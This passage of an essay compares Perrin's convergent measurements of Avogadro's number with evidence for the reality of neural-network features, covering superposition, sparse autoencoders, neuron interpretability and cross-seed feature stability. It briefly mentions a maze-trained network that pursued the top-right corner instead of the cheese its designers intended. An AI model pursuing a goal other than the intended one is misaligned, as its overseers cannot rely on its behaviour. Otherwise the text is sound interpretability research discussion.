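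- The left-hand side is (5 × 10⁻⁶)²/60, or about 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second.
- RT is 8.314 × 293, or about 2,436 joules per standard amount.
- With a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds, 6πaζ is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁹.
- N is therefore 2,436/(9.4 × 10⁻⁹ × 4.2 × 10⁻¹³), or about 6.2 × 10²³.

Because the formula divides by the square of the drift, overestimating the drift by 10% makes N about 17% too small. A typical drift of 1 µm instead of 5 µm would have made N 25 times larger.

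The third method was to measure how grains rotate. Einstein's formula for rotation is A²/t = RT/(4πa³ζN), where A² is the average squared angle through which a grain turns about one axis in time t, a is the grain's radius, and ζ is the liquid's viscosity. A sphere 1 µm across turns about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second, which is too fast to follow. The average squared angle is inversely proportional to the cube of the radius, so it is about 2,200 times smaller for a sphere 13 µm across. Perrin made spheres of this size and used tiny bubbles inside some of them as markers. The spheres sank in water, so he added urea until the liquid was as dense as they were. About 200 measurements of their angles gave N = 65 × 10²².

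### How closely the values agreed

The table shows the values that Perrin reported in 1926, including some that other physicists had obtained. The modern value is 60.2 × 10²².

| Evidence | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 40 to 120 |
| Height of grains in a dilute suspension | 68 |
| Pressure in a concentrated suspension | 62 |
| Chance variations in the density of a concentrated suspension | 60 |
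| Drift of grains | 64 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
| Scattering of light near a fluid's critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

Separate series of drift measurements gave values from 55 to 72. Perrin thought experimental error could explain this spread, which was small given how much he had varied the conditions. The largest grains were 70,000 times the size of the smallest, and the thickest liquid was 125 times as viscous as the thinnest.

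Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, describes earlier tests of the drift formula by Theodor Svedberg, Max Seddig and Victor Henri, none of which confirmed it. Henri, who filmed the grains, concluded in 1908 that the formula did not apply to them. Perrin at first suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He then tried the formula on grains whose size he knew exactly, and in 1909 reported N = 70.5 × 10²², the same value he had obtained from the heights. According to Haw, it is still unclear why Henri's results were different.

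The match was partly luck. Perrin's most careful drift measurements gave 69, close to his 68 from the heights, but he had made them 6 µm from the bottom of the container. His collaborator René Costantin found that a nearby wall slows the grains down, and measurements farther away gave 64. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926) still gave 68.8 for one of the three methods, alongside 68.2 and 65. A spread of ten or twenty per cent is tiny compared with the range of values that might have come out, so the case for atoms still holds, but the episode shows that close agreement can hide an error.

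Coko gives several reasons why the agreement was impressive. The methods relied on different theoretical assumptions and involved different phenomena. Most of the researchers worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have adjusted their numbers to match. And no conflicting result remained unexplained, except perhaps Henri's.

Ostwald accepted atoms after Perrin's work. Einstein later recalled that the evidence had also convinced Mach, though historians dispute this. In 1901 Perrin himself still called the choice between continuous matter and atoms a matter of "taste", but ten years later he published an article called "The reality of molecules". He set out the full case in a book, *Les Atomes*, in 1913. Afterwards, according to Patterson's *Les Atomes* (2010), an article named after the book, almost all chemists and physicists agreed that atoms were real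 physical objects.

### Why the agreement was convincing

Philosophers have read Perrin's argument in very different ways. In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko compare several readings and add their own. Peter Achinstein, for example, divides the argument into two steps. Scientists first ruled out other causes of the movement, such as traffic vibrations and convection currents, which left molecules as the likely cause. Perrin then obtained results that were very probable if molecules existed.

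Stathis Psillos puts the argument in terms of probability. Let *p* be the probability, before the experiments, that atoms exist. Let *f* be the probability of the observed agreement if there are no atoms, divided by its probability if there are. The probability that atoms exist, given the agreement, is then *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *p* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.01, this is 0.92, but if *p* is only 0.001, it is 0.09. So agreement alone doesn't make atoms probable, and Psillos thinks eliminating the rival explanations mattered because it kept *p* from being very low.

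Van Fraassen holds that researchers from Dalton to Perrin gradually added to atomic theory until measurements could fix all of its important quantities. He does not think their main achievement was to show that atoms exist. He admits that Perrin's results can also serve as evidence for molecules, but he finds this an odd way to read them, since Perrin assumed that matter consists of particles. He thinks the experiments ended any serious hope that physics would do better with a rival to atoms.

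One passage by Perrin helps van Fraassen's case. Perrin observed that two formulas containing N can be combined to eliminate N, leaving a law that connects two observable things, such as the decay of radium and the jittering of grains. An instrumentalist could keep all of these laws without assuming that atoms exist.

But Coko counts thirteen ways of determining N in Perrin's argument, which give at least twelve separate connections between apparently unrelated phenomena. If N is only a device for calculation, these connections have no common explanation, whereas a real number of molecules would explain them all. Maddy also objects, in *On the question of realism*, that some scientists in Perrin's day did doubt whether anyone could know about atoms. She thinks the experiments answered this doubt, and that raising and settling such doubts is an ordinary part of science.

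Robert Hudson denies that agreement between methods settled the dispute. He thinks Perrin trusted the height method most and used it to calibrate the others, as one might check a cheap thermometer against a good one. The drift experiments fit this account quite well, because Perrin was checking a formula that had failed for other people. The account explains less well why anyone should have trusted the height method, which assumed that grains have the same average energy as molecules. Perrin called this assumption only plausible enough to be worth exploring, and Coko shows that he defended it by pointing out that the results agreed with estimates from gases.

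Chen and Hricko emphasize that Perrin counted atoms. They argue that separate things can be counted, so an experiment that finds a definite number of them in a given amount of matter is a good reason to believe they exist. They accept that people can also count the characters in a novel, but point out that nobody does this by experiment. Scientists never managed to count particles of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat.

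Chen and Hricko argue that Perrin showed that matter consists of unobservable, separate particles and confirmed Avogadro's hypothesis, but did not confirm the kinetic theory as a whole. He used that theory as an instrument, and some of his beliefs were false. His models treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic balls, and he described the atoms of each element as identical and indivisible, though they are neither.

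This seems right about the theory as a whole, but it gives some of the theory's parts too little credit. If grains and molecules had different average energies, Perrin's count would have been wrong. The agreement therefore supports the assumptions his calculations needed, as he argued, but no others, and it has no bearing on the trouble with specific heats.

### Five tests for something unseen

In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed two requirements for the quantities in a theory, which van Fraassen calls determinability and concordance. A quantity is determinable if measurements can in principle fix its value. The measurement may rely on the theory, as when physicists use Newton's laws to work out a mass from an acceleration.

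To meet this requirement, someone who claims that a network has a feature needs a procedure that gives the feature's value on any input. For the maze network, this could be a formula that turns the activations of the 11 cheese channels into a position in the maze. A claim about a goal needs a procedure for finding out what the network aims at and how strongly. For example, an experimenter could test the claim that the network will go twice as far for the cheese as for the corner, but "it wants the cheese" is too vague.

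Concordance requires different ways of measuring the same quantity to give the same answer. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods are likely to share mistakes, as two probes trained on the same activations and labels might. A better check on the cheese feature would compare the position that a probe reads from the channels with the position that the mouse heads for when researchers edit those channels. For a goal, researchers could work out from one set of mazes how the network trades distance against cheese, then see whether quite different choices, or evidence from inside the network, imply the same trade-off.

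Relying on a theory to test itself can become circular, so the philosopher Clark Glymour added that the same measurements must have been able to refute the claim. Van Fraassen gives an example using the gas law PV = RT, with R unknown. If P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30, then R = 0.2, but almost any other readings would also have given a value for R, so this measurement alone does not test the law. Suppose a second measurement finds P = 3 and V = 1. If T = 15, then R is again 0.2. If T had been 11, R would have been 0.27, and no single value of R would have fitted both measurements.

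Likewise, a researcher can always find the direction that best predicts where the cheese is in a given set of mazes. The claim that this direction is a cheese feature can be shown to be wrong only if the researcher tries the same direction on new mazes or predicts what changing it will do. People defending a claim about a goal can excuse any failure by saying that the network wanted the cheese but got lost, so they need to say beforehand which choices would count against the claim. Researchers ran a fair test of this kind when they made the network trained to reach a yellow line choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

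Brown, Gouy and others took about sixty years to eliminate rival causes. For a feature, the rivals include other properties that occur with the intended one, such as being yellow or being near the top-right corner. Any equally large change to the activations might also have had the same effect, which researchers can check by making random changes. For a goal, the rivals are simpler explanations of the same behaviour, such as a habit of moving right or a stored list of good moves. This test, like more varied training, covers only rivals that someone has thought of.

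Counting is the hardest of the five tests to apply. If a method finds a thousand features when allowed a thousand, and two thousand when allowed two thousand, the count reflects the method more than the network. If researchers kept getting the same number whatever method they used, that would be strong evidence that the network really divides into those parts. It is less clear what it would mean to count goals. A mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner might have two goals, or one goal that combines them.

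A network could fail the counting test and still have features and goals. Chen and Hricko do not think everything real is countable, and they suggest that if dark matter is not made of particles, physicists will need another way to show that it exists. Features might vary continuously, as temperature does, and still be real. The other four tests apply whether or not something comes in separate pieces.

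### Where the comparison fails

Perrin could not see molecules, and he said in his lecture that perceiving them directly would bring "a certitude of a different order". If the energeticists had been able to watch every molecule, they would have had little left to argue about. Researchers have been able to see the parts of neural networks directly from the start, so nobody doubts that the parts exist. The dispute is over which groupings of the parts deserve a name, and looking more closely at the numbers does not settle it.

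Perrin also had formulas to check his results against. Einstein's theory predicted how far a grain should drift, given its size and the viscosity of the water, so an answer that was wrong by a factor of 25 would have been obvious. No accepted theory predicts how far a network's output should move when someone changes a feature by a certain amount, or how accurately a probe should be able to read that feature. Researchers can say that two methods give similar results, but they often struggle to say how similar the results should be. This makes both determinability and concordance much harder to apply, and agreement between methods will be weaker evidence than Perrin had until there is such a theory.

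Features and goals also differ from molecules in having content, meaning that they are about something. Once physicists knew an oxygen molecule's mass and how it moved, they did not also have to ask what it represented. An experiment might show beyond doubt that a group of channels steers the mouse and still leave open whether those channels represent cheese, yellow things or a good place to go. Goals raise the same difficulty, because a network's past choices can fit more than one description of its goal.

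Avogadro's number is also the same everywhere, so a measurement in Paris could check one in Cambridge. Two networks trained on the same task may work differently inside, and more training can change either of them. If they have different features, that doesn't show that either network's features are unreal. The methods therefore need to agree when applied to the same network at the same point in its training.

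Researchers can train a network without a particular feature, or try to give it a goal they have chosen, and then check whether their methods give the right answer. Perrin had no equivalent test, because he could not make a liquid without molecules to see whether its grains stayed still. But training does not always produce the intended goal. The designers of the network that ran to the top-right corner meant it to seek cheese, so a method that identified cheese as its goal would have matched their intention but been wrong about the network.

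## Are a network's own units neurons, directions or neither?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were the wrong candidates for a network's features, though they are the obvious ones. The most famous evidence was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. If most neurons are polysemantic, a realist about features has to look for them elsewhere.

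Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In Anthropic (2023), a rater scored how easy a small language model's neurons were to explain, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year could make sense of only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion.

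### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents features as overlapping directions so that it can store more features than it has neurons. Anthropic (2022) developed the idea after observing that neurons in large language models rarely match clean features.

The smallest case has three features and two units. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, with 120° between any two arrows. The arrows are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and stores the sum in the two units. To read a feature back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the products, and applies a rectifier, which turns negative values into zero.

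- If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the units hold (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 1, 0 and 0. This is exactly right.
- If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the units hold (0.5, 0.87). The readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength.
- If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.5, the readings become 0.75, 0 and 0, and feature 2 has vanished.
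- If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

This tradeoff is worthwhile when features are rarely active. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%.

Someone who studied only the first unit would see it take the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, and might well call it polysemantic. Turning all three arrows by the same angle would store the features equally well but give each unit a different mixture. So if superposition explains polysemanticity, the particular mixture in a neuron is accidental, and a realist should believe in the directions.

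A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, two units store two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, but there are no more features than units and the features don't interfere with each other.

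### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the arrows without knowing beforehand what they stand for. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations, x, and computes a list of numbers f₁ to fₘ, none of them negative. The list is usually much longer than the layer. The SAE then tries to rebuild x by multiplying each number by a learned direction of length 1, d₁ to dₘ, and adding up the results. Leaving out constant terms, training minimizes

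‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers hope that if the network's features are rare, the sparsest accurate description will use the same features as the network.

This hope can fail in the three-feature example. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the units' values are (0.5, 0.87), and describing them with the true directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. But (0.5, 0.87) is itself an arrow of length 1, so a dictionary with room for a fourth direction can describe the same state perfectly with a penalty of λ. If the two features occur together often enough, the SAE will tend to learn "1 and 2" as a separate feature, even though the network stored only three features.

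In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a layer with 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, many of them far easier to explain than the neurons. Many researchers took this as evidence that superposition is real and that directions are the right units. "Towards Monosemanticity", the paper reporting the results, said that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", which is partly a claim about what people can understand. A realist needs to know which units the network uses, and the SAE results might only show which units people find easy to interpret.

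There were early signs of a gap between the two. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the SAE left out was important to the model. And SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get scores for explainability similar to those from trained models. (Different SAEs also often disagree about which features a network has.)

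### Must everything be a feature?

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that networks represent everything as directions and that each direction has one meaning people can understand by itself. Smith accepted that networks represent many things this way. If the full hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network, and someone could check the network for safety by going through the list.

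One of Smith's objections is that there may be no natural set of simple concepts. "Dog" can be one concept or several breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds, or for both. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape. This is the same problem as the spurious "1 and 2" feature.

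Smith also points out that a computation can depend on things that have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher looking at which inputs make it go up might never work out what it is.

The deepest objection goes back to Dennett's example of a chess program that brought its queen out early, although no thought of doing so was stored inside it. Likewise, if the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no internal state that represents the reason. Even where a network has a feature for something, such as Arabic text, naming the feature does not explain how the network recognizes Arabic.

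This counts against treating a catalogue of features as the whole network, but not against any particular feature. The cheese channels in the maze network, for example, could be exactly what they seem. The counter is a problem for anyone who equates being real with being easy to describe, because it would be as much a part of the program as anything else but would score badly on most tests of explainability.

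### The return to neurons

Most language models today are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. The neurons are in parts of the layers called MLPs. A neuron reads the stream, computes its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the stream. In many recent models the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often study these two "poles" of a neuron separately.

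*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata's essay goes much further, arguing that the famous evidence for superposition, which Cammarata helped to find, was a mistake. In InceptionV1, a car feature had appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of a feature being spread out and recovered in this way.

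Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data, but with improvements that other researchers had since invented to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the reason some neurons are hard to interpret, one would expect single neurons in the smaller versions to respond to unrelated things.

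This is a serious problem for the old account of image models, because it tests a case where the two explanations predict different things. But it also suggests that the answer varies between networks. If ordinary design changes can take a layer from almost no legible neurons to nearly all, the new version can't show that neurons were good units in the old one. Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its messiest neurons had mostly come to respond to things related to what they first detected. The essay calls this "recursive generalization". In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

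The essay's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while weaker ones bring in other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. Cammarata thinks no single score is very important, and included one partly because early readers felt lost without it.

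So the 90% figure depends on how generously people group meanings as well as on the network. A story connecting two uses of a neuron is also easier to find after seeing both. For example, hardly anyone would have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy". Watching the neuron develop during training gives better evidence for the story connecting them than being able to come up with one afterwards.

### Few neurons, or very many?

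Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author and, like Tigges, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made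 the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Even with 95% accuracy against random text, most of the passages the judge picks out will be false positives if the neuron fires strongly in only one passage in a thousand. Imitating the neuron's activations is a harder test, because the guesses have to work when used inside the model. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic and that their descriptions are most precise for strong activations.

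They included random-direction baselines, which are the right kind of comparison for a realist. A random weighted combination of neurons also has strongest activations, and an AI agent can describe them. If those descriptions scored as well as the ones for neurons, the scores would reflect the describer or language rather than anything special about neurons. The evidence for neurons is therefore the margin by which their descriptions outscore those of random directions, not the raw scores.

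The most detailed published criticism concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues tested only one model and left untouched an expert that processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

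inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. This does not show that the neurons are hard to interpret. It does mean that a complete explanation of one predicted word might mention hundreds of thousands of them, even if each has a perfectly good label.

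Another of inneratom-ai's findings bears more directly on whether the neurons' labels are justified. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity may come from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the gap is wider when the router is more selective. Cammarata, however, found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

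testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request. "Go to the cheese" described one maze network perfectly until someone moved the cheese, and a neuron's description could fail in the same way outside ordinary text.

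### Described by what they do

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, focuses more on what a neuron adds to the model's output than on what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The software is called John the Ripper, the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like another cat-and-car neuron, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

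In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

Some of this tidiness follows from the arithmetic. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down or reversed in sign, so its output has far fewer ways to be messy than its inputs do. Each list could still mix several unrelated concepts, but apparently few do. The example doesn't establish what the neuron represents. It could be "John", "a question whose answer is John", or two different things that happen to require the same word.

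There is also evidence that single neurons miss patterns that other methods detect. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they looked for a unit that fired specifically on that phrase. They found such a transcoder feature for 75.6% of the phrases, but almost never found such a neuron in ordinary models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

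Yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the transcoder features were "neuron features", meaning that what they read and what they wrote both closely matched a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these accounted for between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. Replacing the MLP with its most active neurons, plus a small learned correction, also changed the model's predictions less than replacing it with the transcoders did, even though the neurons reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. So part of what transcoders capture seems to have little effect on what the model does, and the phrase features could belong to that part. However, neurons became noticeably more polysemantic when the researchers included their weaker activations.

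### What would make a unit the network's own?

A better argument for neurons is that the network's computation distinguishes them from other directions, regardless of who is looking at it or how easy they are to describe. Suppose two units are about to hold 1 and −1. A rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, acts on each separately and gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0). The rectifier leaves this unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the rectifier treats the units differently from all the other directions in the layer. Anyone who described the layer in terms of rotated units would have to describe a different and more complicated function.

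Single entries in the residual stream are not special in this way, because someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave every output unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons, about 459,000 in total, all write into a stream of 4,096 numbers, so what they write has to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress features in this way in the stream but not among the neurons, where the need is smaller and interference would create too much noise. If that is right, whether a network's units are neurons or directions depends on which part of the network is being described.

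The rectifier argument shows that neurons are real parts of the calculation, but it applies to any network, even one with random weights, so it leaves open whether neurons stand for anything. A neuron therefore needs further evidence before it counts as a feature, though less than a learned direction does, because a learned direction could be just a product of the method that found it.

The unit could also be larger than a neuron. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change.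 Keeping them and four neurons that are active on many kinds of text, while removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, because the others make up for it. A researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that none is involved. It seems more accurate to attribute the function to the group, with each neuron contributing to it.

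In May 2026 Goodfire also published a method that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, on the grounds that neurons and other ready-made parts do not always match single computations. Shilov and colleagues found a neuron group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. In the other prompts, the search may have missed the right groups, or there may be no small set of neurons that carries out the computation.

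## Do independent methods find the same features?

Perrin's case for atoms depended on different methods giving nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. The simplest version of this test for features is to train two SAEs on the same layer of the same network, changing only the random seed, which sets their initial weights. If the features belong to the network, both SAEs should find much the same ones.

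### Comparing two dictionaries

The entries in a dictionary have no set order, so researchers first have to pair the entries of one dictionary with those of another, usually by cosine similarity. For two directions of length 1, this means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Researchers either pair each entry with its most similar counterpart or look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They then count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

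Suppose two dictionaries have four features each, and the angles between matched features are 10°, 30°, 44° and 60°. The cosine similarities are then 0.98, 0.87, 0.72 and 0.50. The dictionaries share 75% of their features with a threshold of 0.7, 50% with a threshold of 0.8, and 25% with a threshold of 0.9.

In a layer with 768 units, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so hardly any pair would reach 0.7 by chance, even though a similarity of 0.7 still leaves an angle of about 46° between them.

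The number of features that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appear to share depends on the similarity threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. It pairs their entries twice, once by the weights that decide when an entry is active and once by the directions in the dictionary. Both pairings gave the same partner for 83% of entries, but only 29% also had a similarity above 0.7 both times. Lowering the threshold would count more pairs as matches, but could include entries that respond to different things. In one pair from another comparison, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one entry responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

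Average similarity requires no threshold, but it can obscure just as much. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average of 0.80 on a language model in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. That average could mean that every pair of features scored 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest not at all.

### Changing only the seed

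Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE's dictionary had 32,768 entries, and the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features by the strict standard that Ghosh and colleagues later used. The figure was 30% for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of entries still appeared in only one of the nine dictionaries.

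Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features that the model truly uses. This view is close to instrumentalism about SAE features.

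A larger replication had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model was different, the dictionaries were half the size of the smaller ones above, and a match required only similar dictionary directions.

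Removing the stable features, those that recurred, damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because these are active less often. A typical stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar phrases, while a typical unstable one responded to "Tor" at the start of a word. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

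Settings that the researcher chooses can also sharply reduce the agreement. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that keep a fixed number of entries active on each token. With 64 active entries, 64% of features recurred in all three runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most entries were never active in the 256 setting, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable. The layer has just 512 units, so a description with 256 active entries is hardly sparse, and many dictionaries could probably fit the layer's activations about equally well.

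The matches that Lim and colleagues did find look genuine. At the two sparser settings, matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next most similar feature had a correlation of at most 0.03. They point out that this does not show the matched features do the same job in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output when researchers remove them.

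### What happens as dictionaries grow

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary is simply a more complete list of the same features. They used SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 entries on GPT-2, and looked for a "canonical" set of units, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

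Stitching moves entries from a larger SAE's dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the new entry has supplied something missing. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 entries in an SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size. For example, the larger SAE had an entry for "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

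Entries in the larger SAE dictionaries could also be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of these dictionaries to see whether the directions were themselves mixtures. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not capture everything the Einstein entry represents.

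Enlarging the dictionary also splits features. In Anthropic's early SAEs, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. A realist can accept this, since a species and its subspecies can both be real. But the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so features fail the counting test that molecules passed.

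Absorption is harder to accept, because it makes a feature's label wrong. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with L" and another, perpendicular to it, for "lion". Representing the word "lion" with both incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE can instead learn a single direction halfway between them, with an activation of √2, and switch off "starts with L" whenever the word is "lion". This still reconstructs the word perfectly but reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature implies another. The exception for "lion" in the "starts with L" feature therefore comes from the SAE, not from the network.

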